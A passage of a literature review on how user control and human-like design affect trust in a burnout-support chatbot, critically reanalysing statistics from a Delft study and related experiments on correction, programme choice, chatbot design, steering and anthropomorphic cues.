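Finally, the control scale's question about whether M intended to help overlaps with benevolence. As a rough illustration, suppose that students' answers to this question correlate at 0.7 with benevolence, that the other four questions have no relation to benevolence, and that all five correlate at 0.3 with one another. The total control score would then correlate with benevolence at about 0.21, nearly half the published figure. Recalculating the correlation without the question would be an easy check, but the paper does not report one.

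The students who quit may have had the opposite effect on the result. They probably included many who felt little control and disliked M, and losing people from the bottom of both scales usually weakens a correlation. The true correlation could therefore be stronger than 0.448, but any of these causes could still explain it.

### Closeness and the competing models of benevolence

Degachi and colleagues also tested which combination of factors best predicted each part of trust. They considered nine terms: perceived control, usability, humanness, closeness, attitude to AI, and the product of control with each of the other four. A model normally includes a product only if it also includes both of its factors. That leaves 97 possible models, which is consistent with the published priors.

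The method gives every model a prior probability, measures how well the model predicts the data, and combines the two into a posterior probability. These were the five best models of benevolence:

| Terms in the model | Prior | Posterior | Bayes factor against closeness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.027 | 0.084 | 1.000 |
| Closeness, attitude | 0.011 | 0.053 | 1.568 |
| Humanness, closeness | 0.011 | 0.048 | 1.423 |
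| Control, humanness, attitude, control × attitude | 0.005 | 0.043 | 3.093 |
| Humanness, closeness, attitude | 0.006 | 0.042 | 2.240 |

The model with closeness alone was the most probable. The data were about three times as likely under the model with perceived control, but that model's prior probability was only a sixth as high (about 0.0045, which the paper rounds to 0.005). Its posterior probability was therefore about half that of closeness alone, at 0.043 against 0.084.

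The priors come from a general rule, not from knowledge about chatbots. The rule gives each of the smallest models more weight than each of the medium-sized ones. A reader who thought the two models equally plausible beforehand would favour the one that includes control by three to one.

Even so, no model is clearly the best. The most probable one has a probability of 8.4%, and all five together have 27%, so most of the probability is spread over the other 92. Closeness alone is also a weak comparison for the model with control. The data favour the model with control over the one with humanness, closeness and attitude by a factor of only 1.4, and the two posterior probabilities are almost identical.

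The researchers then fitted the two models by ordinary regression and reported that the one with control explained 64.5% of the variation in benevolence, compared with 36.1% for closeness alone. This comparison favours the larger model, because adding a term never lowers the share of variation explained in the same sample. The extra terms can fit chance patterns in that sample, which is called overfitting. With 30 people, four columns of random numbers would on average explain about 14% of the variation in any rating, and nine columns about 31%.

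The paper also gives a measure adjusted for the number of terms in each model, and the model with control still leads, by 58.8% to 34.1%. The adjustment does not account for the researchers choosing these terms from 97 possible models after seeing the data. The two models also do not seem to cover the same students. The published figures imply that about 30 students were in the regression with control and about 34 in the one with closeness, presumably because some left questions blank.

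With so few students, one or two unusual answers can determine which model comes out best. For example, if one student disliked AI, had a terrible conversation and gave M the lowest marks throughout, removing her might eliminate the apparent effect of attitude. The researchers could have tested for this by leaving out one student at a time, fitting the model to the others, and checking how well it predicted the missing student's rating.

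In this analysis, the data slightly lowered the probability that perceived control belongs in the model, from about 70% to 63%. Its inclusion Bayes factor was 0.745, and a value below 1 is evidence against including a term. The earlier factor of 7.150 came from considering control alone. Knowing how much control a student felt helps predict how benevolent she found M, but it may add little once her other ratings are known.

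The best models of the other parts of trust also did not include control. The best model of competence used closeness and usability, had a posterior probability of 0.238, and explained 59% of the variation. The best model of general trust used attitude to AI and usability, had a posterior probability of 0.147, and explained 57%.

Degachi and colleagues were surprised that closeness predicted competence. They suggest that students who felt close to M overlooked its mistakes, which would be misplaced trust. But M's competence may just as well have made students feel close to it. Experiments on closeness are better suited to distinguishing these explanations.

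### Attitude to AI as a moderator

The paper names attitude to AI as a key moderator of the link between control and benevolence. The evidence is an inclusion value of 1.117 for the product of control and attitude, which raises the probability that the product belongs in the model from about 33% to 36%.

The value of 1.117 is barely above 1, which is the useful comparison, although Degachi and colleagues stress that it is higher than the 0.745 for control alone. The product also appears in one of the five best models, but this adds little because those models are so close.

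The paper's explanation is plausible. Someone who distrusts AI may see a request for corrections as manipulative, while an enthusiast may credit the chatbot with more kindness than it has shown. If so, the link between control and benevolence should be stronger among people who like AI. The paper does not report the interaction coefficient, so readers cannot check whether the effect ran in that direction.

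Only a very large moderating effect would stand out in a sample this small. Suppose 30 students divide evenly into those who like AI and those who don't, and control correlates with benevolence at 0.60 in one group and 0.25 in the other. On Fisher's scale, that difference is only 1.07 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that large.

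### How many students the study needed

The researchers' estimate of 154 to 216 participants, about five to six and a half times as many as they analysed, applies to comparing two groups. Correlations have different requirements, which depend on the question. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming that the true values equal the published ones, the approximate numbers are:

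| Question | People needed |
|---|---|
| Does control correlate with benevolence (0.448)? | 37 |
| Does control correlate with competence (0.291)? | 90 |
| Does control correlate with general trust (0.222)? | 157 |
| Is the correlation with benevolence higher than the one with competence, if those two correlate at 0.6? | 210 |

A sample of 33 was therefore nearly large enough to detect a correlation of 0.448, but far too small for the other questions. The first row is also optimistic, because significant results from small studies tend to overestimate the true effect. If the true correlation with benevolence were 0.25, the correlation observed in a sample of 33 would have to be more than a third higher to reach the 0.34 needed for significance. A researcher planning a replication should allow for a correlation well below 0.448.

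With 154 students, an observed correlation of 0.448 would have an interval from 0.31 to 0.57, and with 216 the interval would run from 0.33 to 0.55. Both intervals would rule out a negligible link, but a larger sample would not show that control causes trust, because smooth conversations could raise both ratings at any sample size.

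## Kinds of user control and their effects on trust

The Delft correlations don't show whether feeling in control makes people trust a chatbot. Experiments can test this by giving some people more control than others and comparing their trust. Researchers have done this with face detectors, exam forecasts and companion chatbots, but they gave people control over very different things.

| Kind of control | What the user does | Example |
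|---|---|---|
| Correcting the output | Changes something the system has produced | A student changes "stop work at eight" to "stop work at nine" |
| Choosing the programme | Picks one kind of help from several | She picks meditation instead of reflective writing |
| Designing the chatbot | Decides how it looks or what character it has | She makes it a blunt old owl |
| Steering the conversation | Tells the chatbot, as they talk, how to respond | She tells it to stop giving advice and listen |

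### Correcting the system's output

People often refuse to use a statistical model once they know it makes mistakes, even when it predicts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use one. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a model's forecasts instead of their own, and they knew that those forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

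When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. People with these options also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed to choose the model. When they could not adjust its forecasts, 47% chose it. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can raise a forecast of 60 only to 62, which hardly helps when the model is typically off by 17.5. People seem to have wanted some control over the result without caring much how much they had.

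These figures measure reliance, since they count people who chose to use the model. In both experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked how confident people were in the model, which is closer to trust, and found no notable differences between the groups. People who could adjust the model came to think better of it only in a third experiment, where participants first spent a round using it. They were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose a model again.

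The forecasters hardly responded to more control once they had a little. If goals work like forecasts, this may help explain the Delft result, because even the control group there could reject M's suggestions.

Later experiments measured trust more directly, and one found that correcting an AI system's mistakes reduced trust in it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 photographs in which an AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes and put mistakes in 18 of the photographs. About half the participants deleted wrong boxes and added missing ones, believing that the system learned from this between rounds. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong. Whatever participants did, the system's accuracy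 over three rounds rose from 70% to 90% for some, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

People who corrected the system trusted it less, by about 0.45 standard deviations based on the published test, and also thought it less accurate. There was no sign that seeing the system improve reduced either effect, although the researchers had expected people to trust it more if it improved after their corrections.

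By contrast, Smith and colleagues reported that trust rose when people could give feedback. Gutzwiller and Reeder (2021), in *Dancing With Algorithms*, studied a method that let people guide a program as it learned how unmanned vehicles should search an area. Their participants preferred and trusted the resulting search behaviour.

### Why the correction experiments disagree

One explanation is that correcting mistakes makes them more memorable. Repairing a box takes longer than approving a good one, so a person who has repaired 18 photographs may remember the system as worse than it was. Honeycutt and colleagues favour this explanation. Noticing the mistakes cannot fully explain the effect, because people in both groups had to spot them to mark the photographs. The extra work of repair may have made the mistakes easier to remember, or it may just have annoyed people.

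Studies of human teams in the 1990s, however, found that people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their input and less when the leader ignored it. If fairness affects trust in systems the same way, a system that acts on corrections should gain trust. The face experiment offers little support for this. Among people who made corrections, those who saw the system improve were more confident that it had used their corrections properly than those who saw no change, but the researchers detected no corresponding difference in trust.

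However, their questionnaire was a poor test of fairness. Participants rated whether the system was reliable, whether its output was as good as a highly competent person's, and whether it was easy to follow. None of these items is about good intentions, which few people would attribute to a face detector anyway. Correction could therefore still have both effects the Delft researchers predicted: lower trust in a system's competence, as seems to have happened here, and higher trust in a chatbot's benevolence.

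Ownership is a third possibility, since people may value a system because they have put work into it. Dalangin, Gordon and Roy (2024), in *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership*, had people train an AI to play Tetris. Trust grew more among people who became more satisfied during the training, but the increase was not related to how well the AI played in the end. This fits ownership, although a pleasant session might also have raised trust by putting people in a good mood.

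Effort should raise trust if a sense of ownership matters most, and lower it if memorable mistakes matter most. Both effects could occur, depending on what the effort is for. People who trained the Tetris player or the search vehicles were shaping how a system behaved, whereas people who redrew boxes were correcting a system's mistakes.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) suggests that correcting an answer does harm when the answer is plainly right or wrong, but not when it is partly a matter of opinion.

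The first new experiment returned to the face detector. In 2020, only the people who repaired boxes believed that the system was learning, so either the repairs or the belief could have lowered trust. The new experiment separated the two, combining some of the old data with new participants for a total of 107 people. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. People who repaired boxes were more inclined to think that the system had got worse, but they did not trust it significantly less. The abstract still reports lower trust. An experiment of this size would miss an effect as large as the one in 2020 about a third of the time, so the new result does not refute the old one. However, the evidence for a fall in trust comes mainly from a single experiment.

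The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It highlighted the five words that had most influenced each decision, and some participants could replace these with their own. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most. Replacing the words had no significant effect on trust in either experiment. Participants in every group came to think the program was becoming more accurate, though its accuracy stayed at 80%.

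The idea is sensible, but these experiments do little to support it. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the three experiments, so there is no difference to explain. The text program also gave reasons for its decisions and the face detector did not, which might account for people's growing faith in the text program. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity within a single experiment.

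Users can make both kinds of correction to a burnout chatbot. A student who changes a goal from eight o'clock to nine is stating a preference, and M has made no obvious mistake. If M takes "I just need sleep" for a goodbye, it has misread her, and retyping the sentence will draw her attention to the error. An experiment that combines the two kinds of correction could find no effect on trust because one raised it and the other lowered it.

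Whether people have to make corrections may also matter. Honeycutt's participants had to deal with every mistake, whereas a tired student can ignore a poor suggestion. Optional correction would probably irritate people less, but neither of Honeycutt's papers tested it.

### Choosing the programme

Choosing between meditation and reflective writing takes less work than correcting a chatbot, because users decide once and have not yet seen any mistakes. Having a choice might make them more committed to the programme, but if the system chooses well for them, they may conclude that it understands them.

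The evidence comes from two trials with nurses, run by overlapping teams in South Korea. Both tested an app, not a chatbot, and their main outcomes were burnout and stress. They can show whether people do better when they choose for themselves, but the only evidence about trust comes from what a few nurses said afterwards.

The first trial, *AI-Assisted Tailored Intervention for Nurse Burnout* (Baek and Cha, 2025), randomly assigned 120 nurses to three equal groups. An algorithm chose programmes for the first group based on each nurse's burnout scores, job stress, ways of coping and working conditions. The second group chose their own, and the third received only online information about reducing burnout. The four programmes were mindfulness meditation, laughter therapy, storytelling with reflective writing, and acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to accept difficult feelings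 while acting on their values. Nurses in the first two groups followed two programmes for two weeks each.

The nurses whose programmes the algorithm chose improved most on two of the three burnout scales, which measured exhaustion from dealing with patients and personal exhaustion. On the third, work-related burnout, Baek and Cha report only a change over time. Stress response fell most among the nurses who chose their own programmes, followed by the algorithm's group and then the information group.

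Neither way of choosing a programme was therefore better on every measure. Perhaps choosing a programme you like brings quick relief, while the algorithm is better at finding one that suits your kind of exhaustion. With 40 nurses in each group and several outcomes, the mixed results could also be partly due to chance.

The second trial could not test the effect of choice because no participants chose their programme. In *Alleviating Nurse Burnout With an Artificial Intelligence–Selected Mobile Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Intervention*, Kim, Cha and Baek (2026) compared an improved version of the algorithm with a blog describing all four programmes. They randomised 162 nurses but analysed 125, excluding 25 who did not finish and 12 whose starting scores they judged to be outliers.

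The table gives average burnout on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the p-value for the group-by-time interaction, which is whether scores changed differently in the two groups. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Type of burnout | Algorithm's choice, start to week 4 | Information only, start to week 4 | Interaction (*p*) |
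|---|---|---|---|
| Client-related | 60 to 53 | 54 to 57 | 0.06 |
| Personal | 71 to 61 | 67 to 65 | 0.08 |
| Work-related | 59 to 53 | 63 to 62 | 0.19 |

None of the interactions was significant. Kim and colleagues still report that burnout fell more in the app group, based on the group effect. This effect compares the groups' averages across all three measurements, including the one taken before the programme began, so the averages can differ even if the app does nothing.

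The problem is clearest for work-related burnout, which had by far the largest group effect but the weakest evidence that the two groups changed differently. The app group's score was already about five points lower at the start. Its members also reported more job stress and more symptoms of stress. Adjusting for both, as the analysis did, widens the gap, because people under more stress would normally have higher burnout scores.

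A simple comparison of before-and-after scores is more favourable to the app. Total burnout fell by 7.7 points in the app group and barely changed in the other, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference, based on the published figures, is about 2 to 14 points. However, this comparison does not account for the app group's more stressful start, and people who join a study at a bad time often improve without help. The programme may well have worked, but the trial is weaker evidence for it than the reported group effects suggest.

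The interviews are more relevant to control. Five nurses from the app group volunteered to be interviewed, and everyone in the group could also answer open questions in writing. Some were glad they had not had to choose. One said that "we tend to choose what we already know", and another would have "picked something I liked, not necessarily what I needed". One nurse sometimes dismissed friends' recommendations because her friends did not really know her, but she felt that the AI's advice came from a thorough understanding of her condition.

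These nurses gave up control and still trusted the system, which does not fit the simple claim that more control brings more trust. But there were only five volunteers, and the interviewer asked them directly how following the AI compared with choosing for themselves. None of them had chosen a programme in the trial, so they had to imagine what choosing would have been like.

Burnout may make people less keen to make choices. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that exhausted people think less flexibly and fall back on passive habits such as denial and self-blame. A nurse who has finished a night shift may prefer one sensible suggestion to a choice of four. A chatbot could compromise by recommending one programme and letting her refuse it. Neither trial tested this, but the forecasters in Dietvorst's study were content with very little control.

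### Designing the chatbot

Designing a chatbot can range from choosing its picture to writing its whole character. Users might trust a chatbot they designed more because it feels like their own, as in the ownership account of correction, or because they know what to expect from it.

In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) tested a minimal form of user control, choosing the chatbot's picture. They had 162 American adults each talk to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Some saw no picture of the chatbot, others picked one of seven animal pictures, and the rest described a character, such as an owl in reading glasses, for an image generator to draw.

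People who had created a picture felt more rapport with the chatbot than people who had picked one (3.96 versus 3.53 on a five-point scale). But neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no picture. These results did not support Brandt and Wang's prediction that any picture would be better than none. A designer who cannot let users create their own picture might do just as well to leave pictures out.

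The pictures had no significant effect on trust (*p* = 0.089). The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a medium effect, but the study could have missed a small one. Even the result for rapport (*p* = 0.013) needs some caution, because the researchers tested seven outcomes. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by seven, giving about 0.007, and the rapport result is above that.

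Brandt and Wang suggest that drawing a character turned people from evaluators into co-creators. As evidence, they report that people who picked a ready-made picture talked more about the AI itself. Conversations about the AI also had the lowest rapport, but this link was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people control over a chatbot's personality through eight sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. Participants set all eight before each conversation and could then move one after every reply. In one of the three conversations, they imagined that they had a big deadline in a week and were already losing sleep over it.

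Average trust rose from 3.57 out of 5 beforehand to 3.85 afterwards, a statistically significant increase. But the first questionnaire measured trust in AI in general, while the second measured trust in this chatbot. After three friendly conversations, people may well trust the chatbot more than AI in general, even without sliders. Since every participant had the sliders, the study cannot show whether they affected trust.

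In a conversation about a nightmare, 63% of participants moved the trait sliders back and forth, for example by starting high and turning them down after seeing the replies. People may not know what sort of listener they want until they have tried one, which is a reason to let them adjust the traits during a conversation.

Some people were inventive when they could design the chatbot's whole character. In *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 22 lonely people in mainland China a tool for building their own support chatbots. Over seven to ten days, the participants created 118 characters, including friends, philosophers, pets and former partners. One graduate student under academic pressure had the chatbot play her doctoral supervisor to work out what the supervisor expected, and had it play a small daughter when she felt lonely.

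Some participants in Zheng and colleagues' study rarely customised their chatbots. One man left the chatbot unchanged for 38 of his 46 exchanges, even though the researchers had asked everyone to customise a chatbot each day. Participants also hoped for an AI assistant that would take over some of the customising. The study was not designed to test whether customised chatbots helped people more or whether people trusted them more. It does suggest that designing a chatbot can be tiring, which matters if the users are already exhausted.

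### Steering the conversation

Users can steer a language-model chatbot by telling it to be gentler or to stop making lists, so it needs no sliders. They may trust it more because it does as they ask and because they can correct a bad reply without starting again.

A chatbot can also adapt by itself, without telling the user. Brandt and Wang tested this in the other half of their experiment. For half the participants, the program analysed small words such as pronouns and articles in the last five messages, then instructed the language model to match the user's style, for instance by being more casual. For the other half, the chatbot stayed friendly and moderately formal. Participants did not know which version they had.

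Participants were less satisfied with the matching chatbot (*p* = 0.009) and found it less personal (*p* = 0.046), though neither result would meet the stricter threshold of 0.007. The difference in trust narrowly missed even the usual threshold of 0.05 (*p* = 0.056). Participants also rated the matching chatbot as less adaptive than the one that never adapted (3.74 versus 4.14 out of 5).

Some of the Delft students seem to have made the opposite mistake, believing that M had improved when it had learned nothing. People seem to be bad at judging whether a chatbot is adapting to them, so how much control they feel may be a poor guide to how much they have.

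Brandt and Wang think that the matching chatbot seemed incoherent because its style shifted too much from one reply to the next, but they did not test this explanation. A small language model may also have followed the style instructions clumsily. They advise designers to let users adapt the chatbot openly instead of having the system adapt in secret. The experiment cannot fully support this advice, because users openly created a picture while the system secretly changed its writing style, so the two conditions differed in more than who was in control. A fairer test would let some people choose the chatbot's style and have the program choose it for others.

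*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) provides the closest look at how people steer AI in everyday use. The researchers studied 24 adults who used general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks, the participants wrote 92 diary entries about their conversations and shared 75 transcripts. The researchers then interviewed each of them.

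Seventeen of the 24 participants described learning to shape the AI's replies by giving it more background, rewording their questions, telling it what they disliked or asking it to remember a preference. One participant felt "unseen" by the replies, rewrote the standing instructions and, in the next diary entry, reported feeling more seen. Another said, "the specificity of my instructions makes me trust the AI a bit more".

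Some participants thought of giving the chatbot instructions as training the AI. In most cases, an instruction only adds to the text that the model processes before it replies, and doesn't change the model itself. The model may follow the instruction for a while and then gradually stop following it.

Twenty-one participants described being in control of the conversation. Many of them did not fully trust the replies and saw judging which ones made sense as part of that control. One treated the AI's answer as a "valuable data point" to weigh with everything else. This control lets people use a chatbot without trusting it very much, and Dietvorst's forecasters may have been doing something similar. Designers therefore cannot infer from repeated use that people believe what a chatbot tells them.

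These accounts cannot show that steering causes trust. Everyone in the study was a regular user, and people who could not get useful replies had probably already given up. Participants were also describing their experience in hindsight, so those who had come to trust the AI may have credited their own skill for it. They may also have trusted the replies more because they had steered the AI toward replies they liked. Half of them worried that it flattered its users, although some thought it was up to them to ask it to disagree.

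Many participants also said that users are mostly responsible when things go wrong, because nobody forces them to follow the chatbot's advice. Most of them assumed the question was about a hypothetical user, and Volpato and colleagues caution that they might answer differently about harm to themselves. If they did apply the same standard to themselves, they might blame bad advice on how they had asked for it and keep trusting the chatbot.

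## How users come to see a chatbot as human-like

Users may also trust a chatbot because it seems human. Humanness appeared in three of the five best Delft models of benevolence but, as with control, only an experiment can show whether it raises trust. Making a chatbot seem more human is not easy. A name and a face may not be enough, and people can treat a machine like a person without believing that it resembles one.

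### Three accounts of anthropomorphism

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. In one experiment behind this claim, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as though to be polite to it. On this account, a student who thanks a chatbot knows what it is, but the conversation is similar enough to talking with a person to trigger the same habit.

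Nass and Moon did not call social behaviour toward computers anthropomorphism, because the people who showed it denied that computers were anything like humans. Kim and Sundar proposed in 2012 that anthropomorphism can be mindless or mindful. Researchers look for the mindless kind by asking how well words such as "likeable" and "friendly" describe a computer, and for the mindful kind by asking directly whether it seems human-like or machine-like. The Delft humanness scale measured the mindless kind, so a student could rate the chatbot M highly on it and still insist that M was only a program. But people also call hotels friendly, so a high score may only mean that she liked M.

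Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo set out in 2007 to explain why some people anthropomorphise more than others, and why the same person does it more at some times. They named three causes:

- Available knowledge of humans. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first, especially when a machine has a name or a face.
- The need to predict. Treating a machine as if it had intentions gives people a way to explain what it does and guess what it will do next.
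- The need for company. People who lack human contact may look for it in pets, gadgets or chatbots.

How burnout affects these causes is conjecture. Exhaustion seems most likely to strengthen the first, because in this theory people start from what they know about humans, and correcting for the differences takes effort. An exhausted student who reads "I understand how hard this is" may not make the effort to remind herself that a program wrote it.

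Burnout could also increase a student's need for company if she has stopped seeing her friends, but someone who has become cynical about people may be cynical about chatbots as well. It could strengthen or weaken the need to predict, since a student who feels she is failing may badly want something she can understand, or may be too tired to care how the chatbot works. Researchers could test these ideas by giving people a burnout questionnaire before a chat and asking both kinds of question about human-likeness afterwards.

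### Appearance and stated identity

Designers can make a chatbot more human-like through four kinds of cue, and experiments often change several at once.

| Cue | More human-like | More machine-like |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A face | A robot icon |
| Stated identity | A first name and a job | A model number |
| Wording | Jokes, small talk and emojis | Short, formal sentences |
| Displayed emotion | Says it wants the user to feel safe | Goes straight to the advice |

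Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026) found in *Why should I use social chatbots?* that giving companion chatbots a face and a popular first name barely changed how human-like people rated them. The 180 participants, mostly psychology students, read invented conversations with five chatbots. In one version, each chatbot had a cartoon woman's face and a popular name. In the other, it had a schematic picture and a neutral name. The human-likeness ratings were 3.62 and 3.56 out of 7, respectively (*p* = 0.19).

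People were slightly keener to use the chatbots with faces (*p* = 0.006), but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for age and gender (*p* = 0.072). The chatbots with faces may simply have looked nicer. The topic of conversation seems to have mattered more, and the most popular chatbot gave advice about a house plant.

A chatbot's appearance may have more effect when it matches what the chatbot writes. Kim and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling the human touch*, tested GPT-4 chatbots that gave people either high or low emotional support, under either a human-like or a machine-like profile. High support reduced psychological reactance, the irritation people feel when something seems to be pressuring them, especially under the human-like profile.

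People who felt less reactance disclosed more about themselves, and people who disclosed more tended to cope with stress in healthier ways. However, Kim and Wang varied only the support and the profile, so these two links are correlations. A student who finds it easy to talk about her problems may also be better at coping with them.

A chatbot's stated identity can affect how much people disclose to it, even when they doubt that identity. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots that followed the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. The questions were about health, work, social life and personal goals. People wrote longer answers to Sam, found the conversation more comforting and were more willing to attribute a mind to Sam.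 They rated D12 as slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions in their answers to it.

Trust did not differ significantly between Sam and D12, but with 22 participants the study could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Most participants suspected that both were chatbots, so the researchers conclude that the introduction itself produced the effect. They may be right, but in a group this small, a few participants who believed Sam was human could have produced much of it. A support service could hardly use this cue, because it would have to lie to people who may be vulnerable.

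### Wording

*Talking Like a Human* (Kumar, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, compared two mental health chatbots that asked the same questions. One was formal and neutral. The other used jokes, small talk, emojis and typing delays, and adapted its replies to how willing the user was to answer. Each of the 30 participants went through three scripted conversations containing questions of low, medium and high sensitivity. They rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to answer the questions, but did not actually answer them.

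The informal chatbot clearly seemed more human (3.48 versus 2.35 out of 5). People also said they would be more willing to confide in it:

| Sensitivity of the question | Neutral chatbot | Human-like chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 3.76 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 2.91 | 3.82 | 0.91 |
| High | 2.56 | 3.49 | 0.93 |

The overall difference of 0.86 points had a *p*-value of 0.040, above the stricter threshold of 0.017 that Kumar had set because the study tested three hypotheses. The 95% confidence interval was about 0.04 to 1.68, so the true difference could be trivial or very large. Kumar had calculated that the study needed 204 people.

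Kumar had also expected human-like wording to help with easy questions and hurt with sensitive ones. The differences in the table are slightly in the opposite direction, but the study was far too small to settle this. Participants also only imagined what they would tell the chatbot, and it is easier to say you would tell a cheerful chatbot about your drinking than to do it.

### Displayed emotion

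Some chatbots now show users a line or two of "thinking" before they reply. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text could make a chatbot seem more caring. Each of 234 Americans told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and, separately, about a situation that had upset them. Before replying to 77 of them, the chatbot spent five seconds showing a statement about wanting to be empathetic and non-judgemental. Another 80 saw a statement about relying on evidence and expertise, and the remaining 77 saw no thinking text.

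The advice came from the same instructions in all three groups, so the displayed thinking was not a record of how the chatbot had reached it. The display still changed what people thought of the chatbot:

| Rating | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (0 to 100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
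| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with no thinking, emotional thinking significantly raised the chatbot's perceived empathy and warmth, while expert thinking significantly raised perceived understanding and trust. Perceived competence did not differ significantly. The five-second wait may explain part of the benefit, since several people took it to mean that the chatbot was considering their problem carefully. It cannot explain all of it, because the wait was equally long for both kinds of thinking, yet people rated the chatbot as more emotionally responsive after emotional thinking than after expert thinking (49 versus 39 out of 100).

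The score for understanding and trust is a weak measure of trust. Three of its four items ask whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and only one asks whether the user trusted it. Expert thinking could therefore have raised the score without affecting trust.

At the end of the study, the three groups did not differ in how strongly they believed that chatbots have feelings or intelligence. Emotional thinking therefore made this chatbot seem more empathetic without noticeably changing people's beliefs about chatbots in general, which is consistent with Kim and Sundar's distinction.

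### When human-like cues put people off

The same emotional thinking annoyed some of the people who saw it. They called it "patronizing", "weird" or "inauthentic", and one participant said the chatbot had tried to express sympathy "but it felt fake". Others only wanted help with a habit and found so much empathy out of place. One person liked the advice but had expected something more personal after reading the thinking.

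That disappointment fits Raveendhran and Foulk's (2026) proposal that AI support seems effective partly because it is more empathetic than people expect. If so, human-like cues such as a warm face and a first name could backfire by raising expectations, whereas kind responses from a plain chatbot may be a pleasant surprise.

Human-like cues can also make people less open. Kumar cites two studies in which these cues increased disclosure about shopping and academic services, and two in which they reduced disclosure about alcohol and personal finances. In *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that people may give a human-like chatbot more respectable but less honest answers to sensitive questions. They also report that human-like counselling chatbots can discourage people who don't want to appear incompetent. This could be a problem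 in burnout, since feeling that one achieves little is part of the condition. A doctoral student ashamed of having written nothing for a month might find it easier to admit this on a form than to a human-like chatbot.

*The Roles of Verbal Socialness and Visual Anthropomorphism*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, suggests why the effects are so mixed. Its two experiments tested each combination of a chatty or businesslike style and a more or less human-like appearance. One included people with low and high social anxiety, and the other only socially anxious people. Among socially anxious people, a chatty style did more to make the chatbot seem to have a mind if the chatbot also looked human.

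People who saw the chatbot as having a mind felt closer to it, and those who felt closer also felt better supported and were more inclined to follow its advice. But people who saw it as having a mind were also more afraid that it was judging them, presumably because something that can sympathise with you can also think badly of you. In the first experiment, people with more of this fear felt less supported. Whether the closeness or the fear is stronger may depend on how much shame the subject involves.

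There is also evidence in favour of human-like design, much of it from shops and customer service. Monteith and colleagues cite studies in which it increased customers' trust, and one in which people lost less trust in a human-like chatbot after it failed to understand them. A human-like M might therefore have kept more of its users' trust after misunderstanding them, which would have improved its ratings without benefiting the users.

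### Five days of friendly chats

Most of these experiments involved a single short encounter, but Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, had students in Singapore talk to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes every evening from Monday to Friday. In another week, the same students wrote a journal instead. The order of the two weeks was random. Of 86 recruits, 52 completed both weeks properly, and they filled in the questionnaires at the end of each week.

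| What students rated | After chatting | After journaling | Effect size | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy of the technology (0 to 100) | 67.8 | 51.6 | 0.74 | Over 100 |
| How alive it seemed (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 2.13 |
| Human-likeness (1 to 5) | 3.20 | 2.98 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Trust in AI (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.25 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The chats made AI seem far more empathetic but left trust almost unchanged. The Bayes factor for trust was 0.18, which favours no difference by more than five to one. Students also reported slightly lower self-esteem after chatting than after journaling (2.63 versus 2.72 out of 4). This difference may well be due to chance, because self-esteem was one of ten wellbeing measures and its Bayes factor was only 1.06.

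The result counts against the idea that a chatbot only has to seem caring for people to trust it. It is a weaker test of whether human-likeness produces trust, because the chats did not clearly make AI seem more human. Ho and colleagues conclude that people may see chatbots as alive without seeing them as human-like. However, the Bayes factor for human-likeness was 0.67, so the data hardly favour either an effect or no effect.

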